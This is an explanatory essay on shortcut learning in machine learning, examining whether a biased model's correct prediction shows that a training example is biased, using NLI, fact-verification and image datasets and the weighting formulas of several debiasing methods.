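# Does a correct prediction by a biased model show that a training example is biased?

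## What "biased example" can mean

In machine learning, debiasing means training a classifier not to rely on shortcuts. A classifier is a model that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as a particular word in a sentence or the background of a photograph. Many debiasing methods involve two classifiers. The main model is the one people want to use. Researchers build or train the other, the biased model, to rely mostly on shortcuts, and they use it only to sort the training data. When the biased model labels an example correctly, the method flags that example as biased and gives it less weight when training the main model.

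Researchers use "biased example" to mean at least four different things, and whether the biased model's correct prediction justifies flagging an example as biased depends on the meaning. One pair of sentences is enough to distinguish these meanings.

### The "never" pair and the data around it

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) discusses a pair labeled contradiction, with "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. A careful reader finds the label by comparing the two phrases. But someone who saw only the word "never" and guessed contradiction would also be right, both here and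 on most other pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis.

The reason is how people wrote the data. The pair comes from MNLI, a corpus of about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built it by showing crowd workers a premise and asking for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. Adding a negation is a quick way to write the incorrect one. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives counts for a training split of 206,175 MNLI pairs. Of the 14,671 pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, 11,158 are contradictions, 1,992 are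 neutral and 1,521 are entailments. The shortcut of guessing contradiction whenever the hypothesis has a negation is therefore right for 76% of these pairs, whereas only 30% of the remaining pairs are contradictions. The 11,158 pairs where the shortcut gives the true label are called bias-aligned, and the other 3,513 are called bias-conflicting.

FEVER, the other training set that recurs in this literature, has the same problem. Its task is fact verification, in which a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write claims and then altered versions of them, 185,445 in all. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this. The pattern remained, however. Schuster, Shah and colleagues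 (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims carry the label "refutes". They also trained BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label.

### Test sets on which the shortcuts fail

Ordinary test data cannot show whether a model depends on a shortcut, because it has the same shortcuts as the training set. Accuracy on such data is called in-distribution accuracy. To test for dependence on a shortcut, researchers measure out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer works.

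For MNLI, the usual challenge set is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It targets word overlap rather than negation. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", a model can correctly predict entailment by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its own words. If the premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", that assumption gives the wrong answer. HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, which test this assumption and two narrower ones (that a premise entails every unbroken run of its words, and that it entails every complete grammatical phrase inside it). The assumption being tested holds in half of the pairs and fails in the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right where it holds.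 Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, though random guessing would score 50%.

FEVER-Symmetric does the same for claims. Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, keeping the relation between claim and evidence but stating a contrary fact. They then matched each claim with both pieces of evidence, so that every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, for a total of 956 pairs. For example, the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" is supported when it is paired with evidence in which Aristotle never went there. A leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the original development pairs to 58.7% on the new ones.

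The standard image case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard image classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The dataset is still in use, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on it and on a version with corrected labels. Waterbirds is useful here mainly because the background of every image is on record, so anyone can look up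 which images are bias-aligned, whereas nobody has such a list for all the shortcuts in MNLI.

### Four meanings

When someone calls a training example biased, they may mean any of the following:

- (a) it contains a shortcut that agrees with its label;
- (b) it can be answered correctly from the shortcut alone;
- (c) the main model does answer it from the shortcut;
- (d) training on it makes the main model rely on the shortcut.

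Meaning (a), which is what "bias-aligned" refers to, depends on the example and the statistics of its dataset. Meaning (b) is slightly stricter, because a shortcut can agree with the label without being strong enough to decide it. For example, a contradictory hypothesis might contain "never", which suggests contradiction, but also "because", which MNLI's crowd workers favoured in neutral sentences. Neither (a) nor (b) involves the main model, but (c) does, so whether an example is biased in that sense can change with the architecture or the training run. Judging (d) requires knowing how the main model would have turned out without the example.

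The "never" pair is biased in senses (a) and (b). It has a negation, its label is contradiction, and guessing from the negation gives the right answer. Amirkhani and Pilehvar looked at which words mattered most to each of their two models on this pair. The biased model relied mostly on "never". The main model used a wider range of words, including "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. It did not answer from the shortcut alone, so the pair is not biased in sense (c).

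Meaning (d) is harder to settle. The pair comes from MNLI's validation data, so their main model learned nothing from it. Even if it had been in the training set, its effect might have been small, because training on an example strengthens whatever lowers the error on that example. If the model could already compare "worked" with "never worked", the error would be small and the pair would do little to strengthen the shortcut. The lopsided count, 11,158 against 3,513, makes the shortcut useful, and any one pair contributes almost nothing to that count. Gururangan and colleagues made the related point in 2018 that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect, and that the fault lies in the distribution of the sample. They added that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, which would create a new shortcut away from contradiction.

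There is direct evidence that (a) and (d) pick out different examples. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's failures on minority groups, and removes the examples that contribute most. Across several datasets, a small number of examples caused a disproportionate share of these failures. Bias-aligned examples usually make up most of a skewed dataset (95% of Waterbirds), so they can hardly be the same set as this small number of harmful examples.

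The four meanings are easy to confuse because the vocabulary is loose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation, and treats the correlation itself as a property of the data. In that usage, a photograph cannot contain a shortcut. Debiasing papers often use the word for the feature, whether or not any model uses it, so a reader can mistake a claim about the data for a claim about the main model.

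### The inference as a chain

The reasoning behind the two-model methods runs through all of these meanings in a few steps:

1. The biased model labels the example correctly.
2. So the biased model used a shortcut on it.
3. So the main model will use that shortcut on it too.
4. So the example should count for less in training.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, apply the chain to text. Their biased model for NLI is a partial-input model, which receives only part of each input, here the hypothesis. Their training losses reduce the contribution of examples the biased model predicts correctly, and in the extreme case the main model learns nothing from them. One of these losses is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains a biased and a debiased network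 side by side and gives larger weights to samples that are hard for the biased one to learn.

Where the shortcuts are known, as in Waterbirds, one can test the inference from a correct answer to a shortcut by counting how many flagged images really are bias-aligned. The inference can be wrong even when the predictions are recorded correctly, because a model can get an answer right by chance or from legitimate knowledge. For example, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a hypothesis-only model correctly rejected "The campaign was sentient", which can be rejected without a premise because campaigns are not sentient.

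Known bias labels don't show whether the main model relies on the same shortcut as the biased model. Even when an image is bias-aligned, the main model can still rely on the bird. Testing this requires evidence from the main model, which can come from comparing the words or image regions each model depends on, or from altering the shortcut and checking whether the main model's answer changes. The natural place to look is among the easy instances, which both models label correctly, because the two models could be right for the same reason or for different ones. Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that the two models relied on clearly different words in about a third to a half of these instances.

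Testing the last step requires training with and without the down-weighting and comparing accuracy on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric or the worst group. A gain supports the method as a whole, but it averages over the effects of hundreds of thousands of weights, so a large share of the flags could still be wrong. Attributing the gain to particular examples requires a method closer to D3M, which estimates the effect of each example.

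### Features that matter without settling the label

So far "shortcut" has covered things as different as a negation and a painted-in lake. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that researchers in language processing often fail to define spurious correlations clearly or consistently. The broadest definition comes from *Competency Problems* (2021), which counts every correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious, on the grounds that understanding language means combining features. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that individual features will correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, so it takes domain knowledge to say which correlations threaten robustness. The broad definition also makes meaning (a) too inclusive to distinguish biased examples from others, because if any word that correlates with a label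 is a shortcut, almost every sentence contains one that agrees with its label.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a more useful distinction, using two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the probability that, in an example with a given feature and label, the label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature to an example with neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. They concede that this definition may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any word.

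Some spurious features are irrelevant to the label, while others are necessary for determining it. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant because any other name would leave the review just as positive. Their contrasting example has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be. Negation is necessary here, though it is not sufficient, as MNLI's 3,513 bias-conflicting pairs show. "Never" is necessary in the earlier pair too, since removing it from the hypothesis also removes the contradiction with "worked". The backgrounds in Waterbirds are irrelevant, like the director's name, because a gull pasted onto a forest is still a waterbird. Good results on Waterbirds therefore don't show that a method can handle negation.

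Joshi and colleagues found this difference in experiments comparing word overlap, which is necessary in their sense, with an irrelevant feature they created by adding "!!" to MNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. Removing the punctuation feature from a model's internal representation did not significantly change its accuracy on the task, but largely removing word overlap reduced accuracy sharply. Balancing the data gave a similar contrast. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels did poorly on low-overlap pairs, particularly entailments, even though overlap predicted nothing in their training data. With the punctuation, there was no large gap in accuracy between groups of examples.

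Reliance on a necessary feature is also awkward to test for. If a feature is irrelevant, a tester can change it and check that the prediction stays the same. If the feature is necessary, changing it should change the prediction, so the tester has to hold it fixed and vary the context, which the model may find hard for other reasons. RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailment pairs in MNLI. Some of what looks like reliance on overlap in HANS may therefore be unfamiliarity with its grammar.

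This makes the word "biased" awkward to apply to a single example. If the shortcut is irrelevant, any use of it by the main model is a fault, so the question is simply whether the model uses it. If the shortcut is necessary, the model has to use it. The main model needs the word "never", and would be at fault if it used "never" but ignored "worked". Meaning (c) then depends on how the main model combines "never" with the rest of the input, which the biased model's correct answer does not show.

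Whether the label depends on a word also varies with context, so it has to be judged for each example. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The woman was happy" and a hypothesis in which the woman angrily remarks that "This will not work!" As in the differential example, the label is contradiction and the hypothesis contains "not". But here "angrily" carries the contradiction, and "not" could be removed without changing the label. A classifier that answers contradiction whenever it sees "not" gets both pairs right and flags both, even though the label does depend on "not" in the differential example. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty. They objected to an earlier method that removed from the sentence representation whatever a hypothesis-only model could use, because the task may need some of that information. Their own losses keep the information but give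 less weight to the examples that carry it.

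## Building the biased model, and what its correct answers show

Whether a correct answer from the biased model means that it used a shortcut depends on how researchers built the model. They can hide part of the input so that the model cannot do the real task, or they can show it the full input and limit its learning, hoping that it learns only the easy patterns. Hiding input supports firmer conclusions, but researchers have to know the shortcut in advance.

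### Hiding part of the input

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) studies visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. It builds a biased model that receives only the type of question, such as "What sport". In the training data, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis". If the biased model correctly predicts "tennis", it has done so without seeing the picture. Its correct answer therefore shows that the shortcut was enough, which is meaning (b).

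The hypothesis-only model is the equivalent for NLI. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained BERT on hypotheses alone and reached 52.5% accuracy on MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 35.4%. They reason that if a model does well with too little information for the task, dataset bias is probably the cause, and they assume that the examples it predicts well are biased.

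Such a model can also be right through legitimate knowledge, as with the sentient campaign, or through luck. Suppose the model had a decisive cue on some pairs and guessed at random among the three labels on the rest. To reach 52.5%, it would need the cue on about 29% of pairs, and lucky guesses would supply the other 24 points, nearly half of its correct answers. The real model surely doesn't divide the pairs this cleanly. A method can discount hesitant guesses if it uses the model's probabilities, but not if it only counts correct answers. Clark and colleagues created an extreme case by adding to MNLI hypotheses a token that ruled out one of the three labels. Their biased model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every training example.

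Hand-made features restrict the model further. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features. Three record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what percentage of them do. The other two are the average and the maximum of a distance in meaning between the words of the two sentences. They also made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so it can only separate entailment from the other two labels and never gives a true contradiction a probability above one half. A correct "entailment" from this model shows that overlap points to the true label, not that overlap is irrelevant. Clark and colleagues describe the features behind their biases as essential to the task.

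A correct prediction is weaker evidence of bias when the biased model has richer features. He and colleagues tried one biased model that adds up the word vectors in each sentence, so it uses every word but ignores word order. It reached 66.1% on MNLI and 81.2% on SNLI, an older NLI corpus built from image captions. They concede that a bag of words still carries a distribution of possible meanings, so the model's success is not wholly due to bias. For the earlier "never" pair, the model's input would include "worked" from both sentences and "never" from one, which is most of what a careful reader uses.

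### Showing the whole input to a weak learner

When researchers don't know the shortcuts in a dataset, they use a deliberately limited model to find them. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a small network, with 4 million parameters against the main model's 110 million, and trained both on the same data. The small network scored 66.9% on MNLI. On HANS, it got 99.8% of the entailment pairs right and 0.4% of the non-entailment pairs, almost exactly the scores of a rule that predicts entailment from word overlap.

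They also sorted 1,000 training pairs that the small network got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared at least five words. This is good evidence that the network had learned both shortcuts, but it comes only from wrong answers, and the method flags correct ones. If the network wrongly predicts contradiction for a pair with "never", that word probably caused the error. If the prediction is correct, the network may have used "never" alone or compared the two sentences.

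The small network's score on the hard part of MNLI leaves the same doubt. This part contains the pairs that a hypothesis-only model fails to predict, and the network got 46.7% of them right, compared with about a third for guessing. Some of the excess could come from word overlap, which a hypothesis-only model cannot use, and some from real inference.

The biased model also has to be severely handicapped. Sanh and colleagues tried biased models of up to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest, the main model got 97% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right but only 28% of MNLI, worse than guessing. They attribute this to the larger biased model being confidently right on more examples, which leaves the main model less to learn from. A model that can do much of the task flags a large part of the dataset as biased, whether or not shortcuts are involved.

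Another way to weaken the model is to give it little data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) keep the main model's architecture but train the biased copy on only 2,000 MNLI pairs, for three epochs (passes through the data), then apply it to the remaining training pairs. Since the copy never trained on those pairs, it cannot have memorised their labels, which rules out one explanation other than bias for a correct answer.

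In a test of this idea, a digit was added to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses. The digit matched the label in 60% to 90% of these cases, depending on the version of the data. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test pairs with the right digit and fell to almost 0% on the same pairs with a wrong one. So a model early in training can depend almost entirely on a shortcut. But a digit that stands for the label is much easier to learn than word overlap, so the effect may be weaker in natural data.

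On natural data the results are more mixed. Utama and colleagues trained ten of their biased models and split MNLI's development pairs by whether a hypothesis-only model classified them correctly. The biased models scored 72% to 77% on the pairs the hypothesis-only model got right and 48% to 50% on those it got wrong. When the pairs were split by an overlap-based model instead, the scores were 79% to 85% on the pairs that model got right and 56% to 59% on the rest. Utama and colleagues conclude that their models capture several types of bias. That may be true, but BERT has already acquired a good deal of language knowledge in pretraining, and a biased model that had learned some real inference from its 2,000 pairs could produce the same figures. Distinguishing these explanations would require pairs on which both shortcuts fail.

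Early stopping relies on similar reasoning. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues, trains an ordinary model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, on the assumption that models learn shortcuts first. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) suggests that early learning favours whichever feature is easier. In its data, the source of an X-ray correlated with the patient's health condition, but a model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the health condition. An early correct answer would then point to a shortcut only if the shortcut is easier than the real feature.

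Utama and colleagues found that after one epoch on 5,000 examples of their digit data, most of BERT's predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess. They therefore prefer several epochs on a smaller sample, which gave more confident predictions.

### A loss that favours easy examples

A biased model can also be trained on all the data with a loss that gives less weight to difficult examples, usually generalised cross-entropy. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced this loss to keep a network from fitting wrong labels. *Learning from Failure* uses it to make the biased network more biased, by giving less weight to bias-conflicting examples.

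If *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy is −log *p*. Generalised cross-entropy is

L = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

where *q* is a number above 0 and at most 1. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives

gradient of L = *p*^*q* × gradient of ordinary cross-entropy.

The factor *p*^*q* is close to 1 for easy examples, whose correct label the model already predicts confidently, and small for hard ones. With *q* = 0.7, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is nine times as large for the hard example as for the easy one. The new loss reduces that ratio to about two, so a biased model can still learn from hard examples.

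The factor also depends only on *p*, not on why the model is confident. In Waterbirds, an image that is easy because of the lake behind the bird is treated the same as one that is easy because the bird is large and clear. A correct answer from this kind of biased model shows that the example was easy for the model, but the shortcut is only one possible reason.

### How much of the real task the biased model learns

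Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, examined the biased model from *Learning from Failure* on several image datasets with known bias labels. In one of them, BFFHQ, the task is to classify photographs of faces as young or old. In the version they examined most closely, 19,008 training images show young women or old men, and only 192, or 1%, show young men or old women. A classifier that used only gender would get every young man and old woman wrong. The biased model got 55.8% of these faces right in the test set, and scored 99.5% on test data that resembled the training set. On a dataset of dogs and cats in which species correlates with colour, it got 36.3% of the bias-conflicting images right.

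These were test images, so the biased model could not have got them right by memorizing them. It had learned something about age, and about dogs and cats. It could also use that knowledge on bias-aligned images, where its use would go unnoticed because the shortcut leads to the same answer. Some young women may therefore have been flagged partly because they look young.

Conflicting images made up only 1% of the biased model's training data, but they substantially reduced the main model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues removed 80% of them, about 154 of 19,200 faces, from the biased model's training data and left the main model's data unchanged. The main model's accuracy on conflicting test faces rose from 62.1% to 79.4%. When they also removed 80% of the bias-aligned faces, accuracy was only 69.1%, because the biased model needs many of these faces to learn the shortcut.

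That experiment used the bias labels, which a real dataset lacks. Their method, BiasEnsemble, has to guess which images to remove:

1. Train five biased models from different random starts, using generalised cross-entropy, for 1,000 steps each.
2. Keep an image if at least three of the five give its correct label a probability of 0.99 or more.
3. Train the final biased model on the images kept.

On BFFHQ, this kept 92% of the bias-aligned faces and 24% of the conflicting ones. The final biased model's accuracy on conflicting test faces fell from 55.8% to 38.0%, and the main model's rose from 69.2% to 75.1%. The biased model was clearly more biased than before, but it still classified 38.0% of the conflicting test faces correctly.

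Lee and colleagues used five models because a single one picks up only part of a shortcut. Gender shows in hair, make-up, eyebrows and other features, and they used heat maps to see which parts of the face each model depended on. For one model, the highlighted area covered 98% of the lips and 4% of the hair. For another, which differed only in its random starting values, it covered 74% of the eyebrows and 18% of the lips. So even when a correct answer comes from a gender cue, it doesn't show which cue, and the main model may depend on a different one. The heat maps also don't show whether a model that depends on the lips uses them as a sign of gender or of age.

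### Memorised training images

Methods flag training images, and a biased model can also get these right by memorising their labels. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, trained biased models for 30 epochs on two datasets with two shortcuts each. In their version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to detect smiling, which correlates with gender and age. In UrbanCars, the type of car correlates with the background and with a nearby object. They measured the error on each group of training images after every epoch. With both ordinary and generalised cross-entropy, the error fell in all groups, including those where the shortcuts conflict with the label. On CelebA, the model trained with ordinary cross-entropy ended with an error close to zero even on conflicting images. At that point a correct prediction is almost no evidence that an image is biased, because the model gets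 nearly every image right.

*Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) also describes this memorisation, which happens after just a few epochs, and uses generalised cross-entropy to avoid it. The results in *Echoes* suggest that this loss does not reliably prevent it.

Stopping earlier doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues point out that choosing when to stop normally requires a validation set with bias labels, which these methods are meant to do without. After only an epoch or two, the model also still misclassifies some bias-aligned images, and even a small error rate matters because there are so many of them. On BFFHQ, a 1% error rate on the 19,008 bias-aligned faces would produce 190 mistakes, about as many as there are bias-conflicting faces.

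To fix this, they make the biased model's training data more one-sided as training goes on. After each epoch they halve the weight of every image the biased model got wrong, but only in classes where its error rate is already below a threshold. Conflicting images therefore lose influence before the biased model can memorise them. They train the main model with the inverse of these weights. For smiling, the main model's worst-group accuracy rose from 36.0% with ordinary training to 58.7%, while its average accuracy across groups fell from 76.0% to 69.5%. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.2% to 48.5% and average accuracy from 60.6% to 63.2%.

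The biased model's error on conflicting training images now stayed high throughout training. The change was smaller on new images. The model got 65.5% of CelebA's conflicting test images right, compared with 68.4% for the model trained with generalised cross-entropy. Some of these images conflict with only one of the two shortcuts, so the other could still lead to the right label. Even so, the biased model can evidently still learn to recognise a smile when it is prevented from memorising training images.

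### Right by elimination

With three labels, a biased model can also reach the right one by ruling out the other two. For example, a model may have learned only to associate high word overlap with entailment and negation with contradiction. If a neutral MNLI pair has little overlap and no negation, the model is left with neutral. Its answer is correct and possibly confident, although the pair contains neither shortcut.

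Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, trace this to the usual practice of training on all labels at once, where the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one label's probability raises the others. They compared this practice with training on a yes-or-no version of the task, using MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise, and FEVER claims with phrases typical of "refutes". When the model was trained on all labels at once, its confidence rose more slowly and ended lower on bias-aligned examples, and it started to rise earlier and rose further on bias-conflicting ones. Both differences are undesirable in a biased model, which should be confident on bias-aligned examples and not on bias-conflicting ones.

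One method first trains an ordinary biased model, whose confidence in the correct label sets the weight of each training example. It then trains one small classifier per label, which separates, for example, contradiction from everything else. Each classifier gives more weight to the easy examples of its own label and to the hard examples of the others, so that it learns only the shortcuts to its own label. The method then combines the three outputs into one set of probabilities and trains the main model with a product of experts.

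Without either change, the main model scored 67.9% on HANS. Separate classifiers alone raised this to 70.0% and the weighting alone to 68.5%, so splitting the labels evidently helps more than the weighting does. The two together raised it to 72.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.1% to 82.7%. The full method also raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 65.7% to 68.1%, and accuracy on ordinary FEVER rose slightly.

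A sharper biased model can still flag pairs like the "never" one, which the main model may solve properly. As one example of better detection, Jeon and colleagues give the premise "That's the only way to keep you from being punished" and the hypothesis "There's no way to keep you from being punished." Their classifiers raise the probability of contradiction from 65.4% to 86.2%, but comparing "the only way" with "no way" also leads to contradiction as the answer.

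### Why a wrong answer does not clear an example

A wrong prediction by the biased model doesn't show that an example is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this with two altered versions of SNLI. The simpler version contains three copies of every example, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by that label. A hypothesis-only model is given the same sentence with three different labels, so it cannot beat chance, even though a model with the full input can read the answer in the premise.

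Someone could catch that trick by training a model on premises alone. In the other version, Feng and colleagues hid the label from both kinds of partial-input model by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
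| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. The two together always determine it, so a model can predict the label without understanding either sentence.

Real data contains milder cases. On the original SNLI, a hypothesis-only BERT got 70.1% right. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, which they describe as solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The correct label is contradiction, and the most similar training examples include children who smile at a camera in the premise and cry in the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment. If such a pair were in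 the training set, a debiasing method built on that model would treat it as a hard example and keep its weight high, and the main model could then learn that "camera" and "crying" together mean contradiction.

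## Turning predictions into training weights

Researchers need a rule for turning the biased model's predictions into a weight for each training example. Some rules use only whether the prediction was correct. Others use the probability the model assigned to the true label, so they can give very different weights to two examples that the model predicted correctly.

### Sorting by right and wrong answers

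The harshest rule deletes every example the biased model gets right. When He and colleagues tried it as a baseline, accuracy on ordinary test data fell a lot. They also tested it on the word-overlap part of HANS, using a bag-of-words model as the biased model and measuring F1, which combines precision and recall. For BERT, deletion raised F1 on the non-entailment pairs from 7.8 to 66.4 but lowered it on the entailment pairs from 67.2 to 5.4. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score about 67 and 0, so deletion had more or less taught BERT the opposite shortcut, answering "non-entailment" when the words overlap.

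A milder rule keeps every example and counts the biased model's mistakes several times. This is the approach of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. The mistakes of their briefly trained biased model form an error set, and the main model minimises

loss = λ × (sum of losses in the error set) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

Liu and colleagues chose λ, the weight on misclassified examples, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with bias labels. It was 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for a hair-colour task on CelebA, and 6 for both MNLI and a dataset of online comments. In Waterbirds, a correctly predicted image therefore keeps its normal weight, while a misclassified one counts 100 times as much. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. The error set has to stay fixed for long stretches. When they recomputed it every ten epochs from the main model's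 own mistakes, worst-group accuracy was only 77.1%.

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, also sort by mistakes, but they first deal with the problem of memorised training images. They train a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to produce images for each label. Nearly all training images with a given label share its shortcut, so the generated images mostly share it too. The biased model trains on 1,000 generated images per label and nothing else, so it has no chance to memorise the labels of real images. Ciranni and colleagues then run it on the real training set and treat an image as bias-conflicting if it meets two conditions:

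- the biased model misclassifies it;
- its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average.

All other images count as bias-aligned. The main model then trains with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group, and each group here is a combination of label and guessed bias. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 90.8%, close to the 91.4% for group DRO with the true bias labels.

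Without the second condition, the Waterbirds result was almost the same (90.3%), but accuracy on the conflicting faces of BFFHQ fell from 74.7% to 71.4%. Only 0.5% of the training faces in this version of BFFHQ are conflicting, so even a few misclassified aligned faces can dilute that group. The second condition also excludes narrow mistakes, so the rule uses more than whether a prediction is right or wrong.

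### Weights from the biased model's probability

Let b(y) be the probability that the biased model gives to the true label y, and p(y) the main model's probability for it. Clark and colleagues use a simple weight as a baseline:

weight = 1 − b(y)

The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raises this weight to a power:

loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ × log p(y)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and with γ = 1 it is the baseline of Clark and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ = 2 throughout, which gives examples a much lower weight when b(y) is high. If b(y) is 0.9, the weight is 0.01, compared with 0.1 when γ = 1.

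*Learning from Failure* compares the two models' losses on the same example:

weight = biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + main model's loss)

The weight is close to 0 if the example is much easier for the biased model, and one half if it is equally easy for both. Ciranni and colleagues use the same formula in a second version of their method, with the biased model trained on generated images. This version reaches 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

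### The gradient of a product of experts

A product of experts has no explicit weights. Its combined probability for each label k, rescaled so that the labels add up to one, is

c(k) = b(k) p(k) / Σⱼ b(j) p(j)

loss = −log c(y)

Training on this loss updates the main model, which then makes predictions alone at test time. The effect on a single example is visible in the gradient. The main model computes a score z(k), called a logit, for each label, and p(k) is proportional to exp z(k). Substituting this into the loss gives

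loss = −log b(y) − z(y) + log Σⱼ b(j) exp z(j)

The first term doesn't depend on the main model. Differentiating the other two with respect to the true label's logit gives

gradient on z(y) = c(y) − 1

The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the true label's logit is p(y) − 1. It is negative in both cases, so training raises that logit, and raises it more when the gradient's magnitude is larger.

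Suppose there are three labels and the main model gives each a probability of one third. The push in ordinary training is then 0.67. In the product, the main model's equal probabilities cancel, so c(y) equals b(y). If the biased model gives the true label 0.9, the push shrinks to 0.10. If it gives the true label 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, the push is 0.60, only slightly less than in ordinary training. The biased model is right in both cases, so a rule that flags every example it gets right would flag both.

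Now suppose the biased model gives the true label a probability of 0.4 and a wrong label 0.55. Its prediction is wrong, but the push on the true label is still 0.60. The weight 1 − b(y) and the debiased focal loss also treat this example the same as the correctly predicted one. So the soft methods respond to the biased model's confidence in the true label, and whether its prediction is correct matters only because correct predictions tend to give the true label a higher probability.

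The gradient from an example is zero only if the biased model gives the true label a probability of 1. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues put this less exactly, writing that the gradient is zero in the extreme case when the biased model classifies the example correctly. He He and colleagues write that the gradient vanishes as the probability of the true label approaches 1, and that it is the ordinary gradient when the biased model spreads its probability evenly across the labels.

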